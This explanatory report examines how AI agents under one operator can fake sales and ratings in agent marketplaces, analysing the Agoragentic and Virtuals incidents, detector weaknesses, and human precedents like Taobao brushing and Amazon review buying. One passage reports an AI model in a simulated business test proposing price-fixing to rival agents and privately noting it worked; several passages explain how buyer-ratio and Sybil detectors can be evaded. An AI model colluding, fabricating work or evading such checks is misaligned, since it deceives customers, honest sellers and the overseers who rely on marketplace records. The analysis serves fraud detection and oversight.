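# Detecting AI agents that collude to fabricate work and inflate earnings

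## How agents can earn from work that nobody wanted

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that acts by itself. Some agents now sell small services to one another, such as a data lookup or a translation, and they pay and rate one another without a person approving each purchase. Every agent has an operator, which is the person, firm or program that controls it. One operator can control many agents and have them buy from each other. The sales record then fills with fabricated work, meaning jobs, sales or ratings recorded although no independent party received anything it wanted.

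Many of these payments are made on a public ledger, a shared record of transactions that anyone can read. Software can open an account on the ledger, called a wallet, in moments and without giving a name. The money is usually a "stablecoin", a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for one US dollar. The x402 protocol, which *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) dates to May 2025, lets agents make these payments through ordinary web requests. A server answers a request with a price, the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the completed payment, or settlement, appears on the ledger. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found a median x402 payment of one cent.

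Suppose an operator runs one seller and ten buyers. It puts ten cents into a wallet and sends one cent to each buyer. Each buyer purchases a one-cent weather lookup from the seller, gives it the top rating and throws the forecast away. The seller then sends the ten cents back to the first wallet. The round costs the operator only the network's transaction fees, say two cents. The seller's record now shows ten sales to ten different customers and a perfect rating. After a hundred rounds, the seller has $10 of recorded sales, all made with the same ten cents.

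Each of those purchases is a wash trade, a trade with the same party (or colluding parties) on both sides. The wallets form a closed loop, because the money never reaches an outsider. The ten buyers are Sybil identities, accounts that look independent but have the same operator. Ramji and colleagues note that a payment of size *w* to an address the operator controls costs only the network fee, ε, while the same payment to an outsider costs *w* + ε.

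Anyone reading the ledger could see that the same wallet first funded all ten buyers. Having a "common funder" is a reasonable basis for treating accounts as a cluster, but it doesn't prove that one operator controls them. A firm might fund ten departments' agents from one treasury, and a currency exchange funds thousands of strangers. A detector that flags those honest accounts produces a false positive.

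### Where the money comes from

Agents that pass the same ten cents around a loop make no profit as a group. The profit has to come from outside the loop, and the slowest way to get it is to build a better rating that later attracts real customers. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as a form of capital. In their model, an agent attracts business *v*(*F*, *M*), which rises with both *F*, how good its ratings are, and *M*, how much history supports them. The effect of *M* explains why an operator would make a thousand one-cent sales when five good ratings would give the same average. A strong record may also support higher prices, which *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) predicts for agents whose contributions prove useful.

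This eventually harms real customers, who choose a worse seller than they otherwise would have, and the honest sellers who lose the order. If the service is decent, the customer's loss may be small. Gatta and colleagues worry about a more harmful version, in which an agent uses its reputation to attract larger sums, takes what it can and starts again under another name.

An operator can earn sooner from a reward pool, and without a real customer. Suppose a marketplace shares $100 among its sellers in proportion to recorded sales. If honest sellers record $90 in sales and the operator records $10 from the loop, the operator collects $10 of the pool and the honest sellers share $90 instead of the full $100. When the marketplace pays in newly issued tokens of its own, the loss is harder to see. Each new token dilutes the share of existing holders, and whoever buys the operator's tokens provides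 the cash.

The remaining gain comes from inflating the figures that young companies show investors. A closed loop raises the number of users, the number of transactions and the total volume, and investors who believe these figures overpay for shares or tokens. A marketplace can profit from this without faking anything itself, which weakens its incentive to look for fakes.

Statistics computed per account also go wrong, sometimes in an unexpected direction. In *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity*, Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues (2025) describe two people who each hold 10 units. If one of them splits the money into accounts of 9 and 1, standard measures show inequality rising, although nobody's wealth has changed. They prove that an inequality measure unaffected by such splitting can depend only on the total. With sales volume, even the total is unreliable, because it grows each time the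 same ten cents changes hands.

### The break-even condition

Let *R* be the reward for faking *n* jobs, *f* the fee per job, *k* the number of identities and *c* the cost of each. Let *p* be the chance of detection and *L* the loss that follows it. Faking pays when

*R* > *n* × *f* + *k* × *c* + *p* × *L*

The price of the job is missing from the right-hand side, because the operator pays it to itself.

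Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loop above runs 1,000 fake jobs and earns the $10 share of the reward pool. Fees of 0.2 cents a job come to $2, and eleven identities at ten cents each come to $1.10. A 5% chance of losing $20 adds an expected cost of $1. The total expected cost is $4.10, which leaves the operator an expected profit of $5.90. The table shows how much each defence would have to change its own term, with the others unchanged, to eliminate that profit.

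| Defence | Term it raises | Break-even level for 1,000 fake jobs |
|---|---|---|
| A charge on every sale | *f*, fee per job | 0.79 cents on a one-cent sale |
| Identity checks | *c*, cost per identity | about 64 cents each |
| Better detection | *p*, chance of detection | about 35% |
| A larger deposit | *L*, loss on detection | $138 |

A deposit is money that an agent locks up and loses if the marketplace finds that it cheated.

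These defences burden some honest sellers much more than others. The 0.79-cent charge would take most of the price of every real one-cent sale. The 64-cent identity check is paid only once, so it is trivial for a busy seller but a real barrier for someone who will make only twenty sales. Honest sellers eventually get their deposit back unless the detector wrongly flags them. If it flags 1% of them, a $138 deposit costs each honest seller $1.38 on average, which is the revenue from 138 one-cent sales.

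There is also a catch in the table, which is that nothing obliges the operator to stop at 1,000. With the same pool and the original costs, profit keeps climbing until roughly 12,000 fake jobs, where it reaches about $31 and leaves the honest sellers with some $42 of their $100. One-off costs hardly matter at that volume. Identities at 64 cents each would still leave the operator about $25, and so would the $138 deposit if the chance of detection stayed at 5%. (It might not stay there, since 12,000 fakes give an investigator more to find.)

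Costs that recur with every job deter faking better. Suppose the marketplace counted a sale only if the buyer had also spent a cent with an unconnected seller, which is roughly the idea behind some proposed ratings for agents. Each fake job would then cost 1.2 cents, but even the first would add only about 1.1 cents to the operator's share of the pool, so faking would lose money at any volume. When the prize is a rank or a score, researchers use the term "attack cost" for the least an operator must spend to reach it.

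### Why identities are cheap

The identity term would matter more if identities were hard to obtain. Douceur argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that they can't be hard to obtain on a large open network unless a trusted authority vouches that each one belongs to a different party. Without such an authority, a participant can only test strangers directly or rely on what other participants say about them.

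Direct tests require each identity to use resources, such as by solving a computational puzzle. A cheat with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can then pass as ten identities. If the tests happen one after another, there is no limit on the number of identities, because the cheat can reuse the same computer to solve each puzzle under a different name. If newcomers are instead admitted when any *q* accepted identities vouch for them, a cheat who gets *q* false identities accepted can admit as many more as it likes. Douceur concluded that stopping the attack would require everyone to have nearly equal resources and all identities across the system to be tested simultaneously, and that neither is realistic at scale.

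Ratings have the same problem as vouching. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) describes an agent that registers identities A, B and C to report good experiences with a fourth, D. A stranger checking D's history finds several satisfied customers and has no way to tell that they and D are the same agent.

Douceur's cheat holds many names at once. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied people who use one name at a time and drop it when it acquires a bad reputation. They modelled strangers who meet at random and can either cooperate or cheat. If everyone treats newcomers well, the best plan is to cheat, change names and come back as a newcomer. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment until they have a record, though this makes honest newcomers suffer for what others might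 do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better once players occasionally make mistakes.

In the break-even condition, those dues are a large part of *L*. An operator who loses only a name loses the cost of building up another, and fabricated customers lower that cost by letting a newcomer fake its dues. Friedman and Resnick considered entry fees, which allow people to trust a newcomer at once but shut out newcomers who have little to gain from taking part. They also proposed a certificate that each person could obtain only once per community and that would not reveal their identity. A trusted authority like Douceur's would have to check that nobody collects two.

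Platforms' existing checks tend to be cheap to beat. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025) reported that vendors charged an average of $0.26 for text-message verification of a fake account in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $4.93 in Japan, where SIM cards cost more and buyers must show photo identification. A fake Amazon account cost $0.12 on average worldwide. The ten cents in the worked example is therefore about right for a site that asks for a phone number, but far too high for a bare wallet.

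Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, required little to register an agent. *Hacking Moltbook*, by Wiz, a security company that found the site's database exposed, reports that the site had 1.5 million registered agents and about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. The site did not limit how fast anyone could register more. Reid and colleagues cite the gap as some evidence of fabricated identities. One reason to agree is that Gal Nagli, the Wiz researcher, told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the 1.5 million included Nagli's accounts, the remaining owners averaged closer to 30 agents each. Running 30 agents isn't fraud, so the figures are much better evidence of how easy registration was than of how many owners meant to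 deceive anyone.

### When the colluders are copies

People who fake sales together have to find one another, split the proceeds and hope that nobody talks. Competition authorities encourage cartel members to talk by offering immunity to the first to report. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how MAN escaped a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a price-fixing cartel of European truck makers, and suggests offering AI agents similar immunity. That could work between agents with different operators. It has little effect when the buyers and the seller are copies of one model under one operator, because the same operator receives the reward for confessing and pays the fine on the other copies. Someone else could still expose the scheme, such as an employee or a model provider that reads its logs. But the operator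 doesn't have to recruit accomplices, since it can add a buyer by running another copy.

Copies of the same model do not necessarily collude well. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog. That player can pay to show the animal to its partner, or signal for free with a lamp whose meaning the two have never agreed. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 took the safe, paid option about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time, and it turned the lamp on regardless of which animal it saw, which made the signal useless. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did coordinate with itself. Failures like GPT-5.2's give a marketplace little protection, because the operator of a closed loop can tell each copy what to buy and when, and a short script could make the payments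 without an AI model.

A language model can write a thousand different fake reviews for very little money, whereas a human ring that needs that many tends to repeat itself or pay for the labour. Readers can't be relied on to notice the fakes. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025), people told real product reviews from machine-written ones with 50.8% accuracy, which is about chance, and language models did no better. Payments are therefore a more promising place to look for collusion than the reviews themselves.

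### How this differs from price-fixing

"Collusion" between AI agents more often refers to price-fixing, in which rival sellers agree to charge more. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a simulated business test by the company Andon Labs in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to competing agents and later noted privately that the coordination had worked. Price-fixers are all sellers, and they make real sales to real customers, who get what they ordered but overpay. In a closed loop, the colluders are both the buyers and the sellers, so the price hardly matters because the money returns to them, and the harm comes from outsiders believing the record. Investigators can look for a cartel by comparing prices with what competition would produce, but to find fabricated work they have to trace who funded the buyers and whether the seller's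 takings ever left the group.

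## Two agent marketplaces where sellers appeared to buy from themselves

Agoragentic, a marketplace where AI agents buy small services from one another, opened on February 28, 2026. Two days later, one seller began making thousands of sales, all apparently to itself. These details come from Agoragentic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in showing that it had since fixed the problem.

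### Thirty buyers in four hours

The seller registered on March 2 under the name Revenue Cell 27b3. It listed 15 services in categories such as analytics and security, all at the minimum price of one cent per call. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which reviewed listings for the site, approved all 15. It had little reason to reject them, because the services returned valid responses and the suspicious buying had not started.

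The same day, 30 buyer accounts appeared in what Agoragentic describes as six waves.

| When the accounts appeared | Buyer accounts | Time between first and last | Calls they made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 07:11–08:57 | 9, including SolBuilder and DataForge | 106 minutes | 5,016 |
| 08:27 | 2 named Scanner Bot | 7 seconds | 100 |
| 09:29 | 5 named SmartAnalyzer | 17 seconds | 628 |
| 10:02 | 8, BuyerX1 to BuyerX8 | 34 seconds | 224 |
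| 10:50–11:08 | 2, DataProcessor and DataBuyerBot | about 18 minutes | 44 |
| 11:08 | 4, BuyerBot-1 to BuyerBot-4 | 2 seconds | 40 |

All 30 bought only from Revenue Cell. Agoragentic counts 6,039 of these calls, or 96.1% of the 6,281 on the whole site. The waves in its own table add up to 6,052, but other figures support 6,039. Subtracting the honest sellers' successful calls from the site's total leaves 5,987 for Revenue Cell, and adding its 52 recorded failures gives 6,039. Agoragentic also writes that internal assessments cited the inflated totals "for weeks", but the site had been open for only 12 days by the date of its closing status report.

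Revenue Cell easily passed 100 successful calls, the threshold for a seller tier called "Audited", because the site counted every call, no matter who made it. The homepage also showed the inflated totals. Recorded revenue was $63.67, of which the six genuine sellers had brought in perhaps $2 or $3.

### What the operator paid

Agoragentic charged the buyer one cent per call, credited the seller with $0.0095 and kept the remaining $0.0005. The 6,039 calls therefore cost the operator about $3 in fees. Agoragentic also confiscated the seller's $5 deposit, bringing the operator's total cost to about $8. The company puts the operator's investment at about $60, or one cent per call, but 95% of that money went into the operator's own seller account.

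The operator's true loss could have been higher or lower. Agoragentic set the accounts' balances to zero when it shut them, so the operator also lost any of Revenue Cell's roughly $57 in takings that was still on the site. The company wiped out "promotional credits" at the same time, so the site itself may have given the buyers some of the money they spent. It doesn't report either amount.

Reaching the "Audited" tier took only 100 successful calls, which cost five cents in fees. The other fake calls, about 98% of the total, did nothing for the seller's tier, but they raised the site's public totals and made the fraud very easy to notice.

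It is unclear how the operator expected to profit. The honest sellers had earned so little that winning every real customer on the site would not have covered the deposit. An early lead might have been profitable if the marketplace had grown. The operator may also have been trying out a bot, or carelessly running too many tests of its own listings, which would explain names like BuyerBot-1. Either way, the calls would count as fabricated work. Agoragentic doesn't identify the operator or give evidence that an AI model thought up the scheme.

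### Five detectors that nobody had switched on

Agoragentic already had a fraud module for catching this, with five detectors, but the company had not connected it to the scheduler that runs the site's periodic jobs, so none of the detectors ran on Revenue Cell. The only automatic defence that responded was a limit on requests from each internet address. The company had set the limit to stop floods of traffic, and it only slowed the buyers down.

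The company says each of the five would have caught Revenue Cell. It doesn't report testing them on the stored records, and its evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The Sybil-cluster detector looks for bursts of new accounts, and five in 17 seconds would presumably have triggered it. Agoragentic remarks that nobody creates eight accounts in half a minute by hand, but registration is meant to be automated. Agoragentic's *Your Agent Can Earn USDC* invites software to register with a single request and promises "No approval queue", so a firm enrolling eight of its own agents could produce the same burst. The signal is also weakest for the nine buyers in the first wave, which made 83% of the calls but appeared over nearly two hours.

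A second detector, for velocity spikes, would have done better against that wave. It looks for sudden jumps in activity, and SolBuilder alone made 1,150 calls in one session, almost five times as many as all honest buyers had made since the launch. (An honest customer with 1,150 documents to process would look similar, at least until someone asked what else it bought.)

The self-dealing detector is supposed to flag a sale when the same operator is on both sides. That is what an investigator wants to establish, and Agoragentic doesn't explain how the software could have determined that 31 separately registered accounts had one operator.

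The reciprocal-loop detector should look for money returning to where it started, but the only evidence Agoragentic cites for it is an average price of one cent per call. That price is ordinary for agent services; Ramji and colleagues found that the median x402 payment was also one cent. A loop would show up as Revenue Cell's takings returning to its buyers, and Agoragentic doesn't report tracing where those takings went.

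The evidence is weakest for refund farming, which means deliberately causing calls to fail in order to collect refunds. Agoragentic cites Revenue Cell's 52 failures, but those were 0.9% of its calls, while about 10% of the calls to honest sellers failed. A detector based on failure rate would therefore have been more likely to flag the honest sellers than Revenue Cell.

The company caught Revenue Cell through a routine audit of 22 database queries. Counting calls by seller showed that one account had 96% of the total. The auditors then checked when its buyers had registered, how they were named and where else they had shopped. Such a simple count works on a tiny site with a greedy operator. If Revenue Cell had stopped at the 100 calls it needed for its badge, it would have had under a third of the site's traffic. On a busy marketplace, it would not have stood out from the other sellers.

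### What Agoragentic changed

The detectors now run every five minutes and give each case a score. Nothing happens below 40. From 40 to 79, Claude Sonnet 4 reviews the case and can issue a warning. At 80 or above, Opus 4.6 decides whether to warn, suspend, ban or dismiss. An automated test checks that the scan is scheduled when the site starts, which addresses the actual failure. Public totals now exclude banned accounts and the company's own traffic and tests.

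Agoragentic also changed the tier rules to count only successful calls, and it says its fixes would have prevented the inflated reputation entirely. The new count would not have been enough on its own, since nearly 6,000 of Revenue Cell's calls succeeded. Excluding banned accounts works only after someone has noticed and banned them. The company lists a stricter requirement for distinct external buyers as a next step. Thirty accounts are already distinct, so its effect would depend on how the site decides which buyers are external.

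Meanwhile, cheating became cheaper. Agoragentic's *The capability layer for autonomous agents* describes later terms of a 3% fee and a $1 deposit, down from 5% and $5 in the incident. Under those terms, the same calls would cost about $1.80 in fees, or $2.80 including the deposit. A $5 deposit tied up more money than the genuine sellers had earned combined, so there was a case for lowering it. Reputation also stayed cheap. A listing record that Agoragentic published in April shows a seller with a "trusted" badge, eight paid sales and one verified review. At the listing's price of ten cents a call, a seller could buy from itself eight times for 2.4 cents in fees, although the badge may also depend on other things.

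By October 2026, the site had suspended paid purchases. Agoragentic's *Let agents act. Keep authority in human hands* reports 1,446 successful calls to its public listings, less than a quarter of what Revenue Cell had faked in one morning. Of the 1,446 calls, 1,080 went to a free test service called Agent Echo.

### The reward pool at Virtuals

Sellers had an obvious motive to fake sales on Virtuals Protocol, a much larger platform for creating AI agents and trading tokens linked to them. Its agents hire one another through the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). In February 2026, Virtuals announced that it would pay up to $1 million a month to agents that sold services through ACP. The money came from the platform's revenue, according to SalesTechStar's *Virtuals Protocol Launches First Revenue Network to Expand Agent-to-Agent AI Commerce*. That revenue consists of fees on token launches, trading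 and services, so people trading agent tokens helped fund the payments.

ACP holds the buyer's payment in escrow until the work is done. Noda (2026), in *Virtuals Protocol's $479M AGDP*, argues that this makes faking activity expensive because the buyer has to put up real money. But when the same operator runs both the buyer and the seller, most of the money comes back when escrow releases it. Blockworks, a crypto research firm, describes a split in which 60% of ACP fees go to the agent's team and 30% to buying back the agent's token. An operator that buys from itself for $1 would then recover 60 cents at once. Another 30 cents would support the price of a token it may hold in quantity, and the operator would lose the last 10 cents. A dollar of fake revenue therefore costs between 10 and 40 cents.

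Virtuals paid the rewards in rounds called epochs. In the first, agents recorded just over $1 million in revenue and received half a million dollars in rewards, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtual Protocol completes first epoch of Revenue Incentives for AI* (2026; its headline gives $1 million). At nearly 50 cents per dollar of sales, the rewards were enough to make faking sales profitable across the whole range of costs. The article also reports that some participants tried to manipulate the system.

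The second round paid much less per dollar. Its 3,421 agents recorded $2.8 million and shared about $200,000, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Virtuals experiences 128% growth in agent transactions as Epoch 2 concludes* (2026). That is about seven cents per dollar, which would not cover even the lowest estimate of the cost, so the average faker should have lost money. A large operator near the top of the rankings, however, could have collected far more than seven cents. Participants also couldn't know the rate until the round ended, and some may have kept faking sales in the hope of another 50 cents.

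### Dividing buyers by sales

A user of ACP accused most of its sellers of cheating. degenpepe7, in *[agdp.io] Add wash trading detection*, a public issue on the code-sharing site GitHub, divided the number of unique buyers by the number of transactions for each of about 657 active agents. By this measure, about 90% of them were "suspicious" or worse. At the time, a $163,000 pool was rewarding revenue. Some of the agents with the highest revenue had thousands of transactions but only one or two buyers.

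Turned upside down, the ratio is just the average number of purchases per buyer.

| Unique buyers ÷ transactions | Label in the issue | Average purchases per buyer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 or more | Legit | 3.3 or fewer |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | Mixed | 3.3 to 10 |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | Suspicious | 10 to 33 |
| Below 0.03 | Wash trading | More than 33 |

About 90% of the agents had customers who came back more than ten times on average. Wash trading would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary software that calls the same service every hour. A seller with one customer who makes 1,000 real calls gets a score of 0.001 (one customer divided by 1,000 calls), far into the "wash trading" range.

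A seller with many customers can also be labelled a wash trader just because those customers stay. Suppose 200 unconnected subscribers each use a service once a day. The seller is labelled "legit" for the first three days, "mixed" from day 4, "suspicious" from day 11 and "wash trader" from day 34.

The largest seller on ACP can't pass the buyer-to-job ratio test. RNWY's *Virtuals ACP Agent Rankings*, an outside count of jobs on the public ledger, found 27,441 buyer addresses by March 2026 and one seller address with 1.38 million jobs, counted when buyers created them and not when sellers finished them. Even if every buyer had used that seller, its ratio would have been only 0.02. To be rated "legit" it would have needed 414,000 buyers, about 15 times as many as existed. RNWY thinks the address probably belongs to a heavily used utility such as Ethy AI. That agent automates transactions on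 the ledger for its users, so one would expect it to have many small jobs from the same people. The ratio therefore can't show whether the seller's traffic is honest.

The rule is also easy to evade. An operator planning 1,000 fake sales needs 30 buyer accounts to avoid the "wash trading" label and 300 to be labeled "legit". A single command creates another agent with its own wallet, according to *ACP — Agent Commerce Protocol CLI*, Virtuals Protocol's guide to the platform's command-line tool. An operator could even use just one buyer and spread its purchases over many sellers, because any agent with three sales or fewer scores at least 0.33.

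Revenue Cell had 30 buyers and 6,039 calls, a buyer-to-call ratio of 0.005, which the rule correctly classifies as wash trading. If the same 30 buyers had stopped at the 100 calls needed for the "Audited" tier, the ratio would have been exactly 0.3, and the rule would have classified Revenue Cell as "legit".

degenpepe7 had an interest in the matter, having helped to build a rival dashboard that already displayed these labels. The issue asked Virtuals to do the same, to show each agent's number of unique buyers and to give that number weight in the rankings. It also asked for agents below 0.03 to be flagged or pushed down the list. The more modest of these requests, publishing the buyer count, seems sensible whatever one thinks of the cut-offs, since a customer looking at an agent with thousands of sales and two buyers could then ask who the two are.

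The issue had no assignee and no linked code change. Virtuals moved in a similar direction, though nothing connects its decisions to the complaint. After the first round, it introduced an "Agent Score" to counter spam and reward farming. The Bitcoin Street Journal reports that for the third round it planned to favour revenue from diverse buyers and tighten its limits on concentrated spending. Such a rule would reduce the reward of an honest specialist with one large client, but this is milder than a public accusation of fraud. To get around it, an operator buying from itself would have to spread its spending over more accounts. A common funder might reveal that those accounts are linked, but *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) points out that honest agent platforms produce the same pattern.

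It is not known how much of the trade on Virtuals was real. The platform had announced $479 million of "agentic GDP" by February 2026, but that measure can include the value of assets traded and payments between agents, so it rises when the same capital moves repeatedly. Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2026* (2026) uses the platform's own figures to put the agents' total revenue at $4.08 million by October, less than 1% of that sum. If those figures count revenue in the same way as the reports on the reward rounds, agents had recorded more than two thirds of the $4.08 million by the end of the second round. Such a slowdown would be consistent with rewards having inflated the market, but also with a passing craze among real users.

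Coin Bureau suggests that independent buyers who keep returning after the rewards end would be stronger evidence of demand, but it found no clear public data on how many do. The ratio in the GitHub issue would count each of those return visits against the seller.

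## Fake purchases on Taobao and bought reviews on Amazon

Online sellers were hiring strangers to pose as customers long before they had AI agents to do it. In "brushing", a seller pays someone to place an order, ships nothing or an empty parcel, and collects a top rating for the sale. This is fabricated work done with human accomplices, who leave traces.

### Inside the market for fake Taobao orders

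*E-commerce Reputation Manipulation* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2015) studied five websites where sellers on Taobao, a Chinese marketplace, hired fake buyers. The seller first deposited the price of the goods and a commission with the website. A worker then searched Taobao for the product, often looked around a few other shops to seem genuine, and usually paid with their own money. Taobao's payment system, Alipay, held the payment until delivery.

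Taobao required a tracking number for physical goods, so the seller bought an unused courier label from the website for 40 to 70 cents. A few days later, the worker confirmed that the goods had arrived and left a glowing review. Alipay paid the seller, and the website repaid the worker and passed on 80% of the commission.

The average commission was 28 to 38 cents, depending on the website. With a 40-cent label, a fake sale cost the seller 70 or 80 cents, about 5% of the average order of $16. Much of the procedure existed because the participants couldn't trust one another. A worker might take the reward and then ask Taobao for a refund, so some sellers accepted only workers who had left a deposit with the website. The operators of at least two websites had reportedly run off with millions of dollars.

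The researchers opened an account on each website and ran software that copied the listings around the clock. The listings hid the names of the shops, so the researchers accepted tasks by hand, noted which shop each one led to, and then withdrew. In two months of 2014, they recorded 219,165 tasks from 11,130 sellers and identified 4,109 of the shops.

Taobao gave a shop one reputation point for each completed sale with a good rating. Xu and colleagues compared the brushing shops with 4,000 randomly chosen shops of similar ages and trades. Among clothing shops up to two years old, the median brushing shop gained 22 to 30 points in four weeks, depending on its age, and the median ordinary shop gained none. The cutoff for the top quarter was 50 to 82 points among brushing shops and 5 to 8 among ordinary shops. The study's headline figure of ten times faster growth comes from this top-quarter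 comparison.

This is good evidence that the fake sales counted, but weaker evidence that real customers followed. Sellers posted about ten tasks a month on average, and the median brushing shop gained more points than that. Real customers may account for some of the difference, but so may fake orders that the researchers missed. The shops they identified were also probably the ones that posted the most tasks.

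Taobao penalised 89 of the 4,109 shops, or 2.2%, by wiping out their reputation or closing them. That figure covers only the period of the study, and a seller who brushed for years would have run a higher risk. But a quarter of the shops were less than six months old and had little reputation to lose.

One website also sold reputation points in bulk to sellers who handed over control of their shops. Its published prices were $96 for 251 points and $2,080 for 10,001. The researchers followed 12 customers, all of whom received their points within a day. Two then lost their entire reputation within ten days. The sample is tiny, but the rate is much higher than 2.2%. A jump of hundreds of points in a day is also easy to spot.

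Xu and colleagues suggested shutting down the websites and freezing the Alipay accounts where the sites held deposits. They also wanted Taobao to check tracking numbers with couriers, since the only real difference between a fake purchase and a genuine one was whether the goods arrived.

### Refunds for five stars on Amazon

On Amazon, sellers buy reviews from people who actually receive the product. A seller posts pictures of a product in a private Facebook group. A member buys it, leaves a five-star review and gets the price back through PayPal, sometimes plus a commission.

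*Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) found about 23 such groups operating on a given day in 2020. The groups averaged 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. Research assistants picked products at random from the groups every week, collecting about 1,500 whose sellers were definitely recruiting reviewers. Earlier researchers had mostly used fakes written for experiments or reviews that platforms had already filtered out, and the filtered reviews don't include fakes that the platforms missed.

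All the requests were for positive reviews of the seller's own product. A seller that refunds a reviewer for buying its product gets much of the money back through Amazon, whereas a seller that buys a fake negative review of a rival's product has to pay that product's full price.

*Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, by He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, reports that a product's average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars during a campaign. The gain began to fade about two weeks after recruiting started. The effect on sales is harder to isolate, because a seller might advertise or cut prices at the same time. The researchers used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to address this, and concluded that the manipulation itself had a large effect on sales.

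*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) found that after sellers stopped buying reviews, ratings fell and one-star reviews became more common, especially for young products. This counts against the argument that bought reviews help good new products get noticed. Because of the drop in ratings, one of the researchers advised readers of Nautilus to trust the most recent reviews.

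### Finding the sellers through shared reviewers

In the network study, He et al. linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both, without using the text of the reviews. They calculated how central each product was in the network and how tightly its neighbours were connected, which is called its "clustering coefficient". For example, if a product shares reviewers with four others, those four form six pairs. If five of those pairs also have reviewers in common, the product's clustering coefficient is 5/6, which is very high.

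Products with bought reviews share more reviewers than other products do because their sellers recruit from the same small pool. Suppose two products each get 100 reviews from people chosen at random from a Facebook group of 16,000. They will share 0.6 reviewers on average (100 × 100 ÷ 16,000). If the reviewers are instead chosen from the 6.1 million people who reviewed Amazon's home and kitchen products, the average is 0.0016, nearly 400 times smaller. A seller can rewrite a suspicious review in a minute, but to avoid the overlap they would have to find people who review for nobody else. Such people are scarce because recruits want a steady supply of free products.

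The team trained a classifier on 80% of the products, including 2,714 competitors of the known buyers, and tested it on the rest.

| Information used | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared-reviewer network | 82.1% | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81.1% | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 77.0% | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 59.9% | 34.3% | 20.8% |
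| Everything | 86.0% | 83.2% | 11.9% |

Of any single kind of information, the network catches the most review buyers, but text does best in the last column, which matters more to an honest seller. When few sellers cheat, false positives can also outnumber correct flags. If 50 products in 1,000 had bought reviews, the full model would catch 42 of them and wrongly flag 113 others, so nearly three quarters of the flagged products would be innocent. The real error rate may be lower, because the comparison products were close rivals of the cheats and some may have bought reviews without the researchers noticing.

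The method can also be used without any known cheats. He et al. sorted 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 groups by their network features and other data. Two groups, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those that the trained classifier flagged. This test is partly circular, because the classifier relies on many of the same features as the sorting, but the sorting still gives a platform a short list to investigate.

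Two members of the team and new co-authors have since reported further support for this approach. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) used only public data to identify 92.2% of the reviewers whom the researchers had separately observed being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews, 87 were for products that had appeared in the Facebook groups. The researchers estimate that about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases on Amazon is part of a coordinated campaign.

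If Amazon banned every seller the classifier flagged, a seller could get a rival banned by buying reviews for the rival's products. He et al. prefer moving suspected products down the search results, which takes away the profit and does less damage than a ban when the suspicion is wrong.

### The Federal Trade Commission's rule

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, has had a specific rule against fake reviews since October 21, 2024. A business breaks it by writing, buying or selling a review that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product or what they experienced. The rule also forbids suppressing negative reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog.

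Enforcement started slowly. Fourteen months after the rule took effect, the FTC sent its *Warning Letter* (2025) to ten companies it did not name. In April 2026 it brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that supposedly made children taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand of the five-star reviews on the company's website. The final order imposed a $4 million judgment but requires only $750,000, because TruHeight could not pay more. Even if the whole $750,000 were for the reviews rather than the health claims, it would come to at most a few hundred dollars per fake review.

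The next case is the closest to a closed loop, because one operator allegedly invented both the sellers and the customers. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses Premium Home Service, a Chicago company, of posing as thousands of local repair firms. According to the complaint, a customer named "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 electrical firms around the country in about January 2024, but the company had invented all 29 firms and had no Lance Smith in its customer database. The "owner" replied to one of these reviews by thanking "James" instead of Lance. Of the 142 reviews of the company's app on Google's store, 61 were five-star reviews from accounts apparently created in the same month, and 12 of those accounts seemed to share an internet address.

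In October 2026 a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics Corporation at the FTC's request. *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026) reports that the agency alleges the company failed to deliver the help it sold to victims of sexual blackmail, and that the allegations also cover its reviews. The following month the clothing retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million to settle claims that included misleading customers about whether its reviews were authentic. Shein admitted no liability, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations*. The settlement also covers delivery times and the origin of Shein's cotton, so the sum is a poor guide to the price of a fake review.

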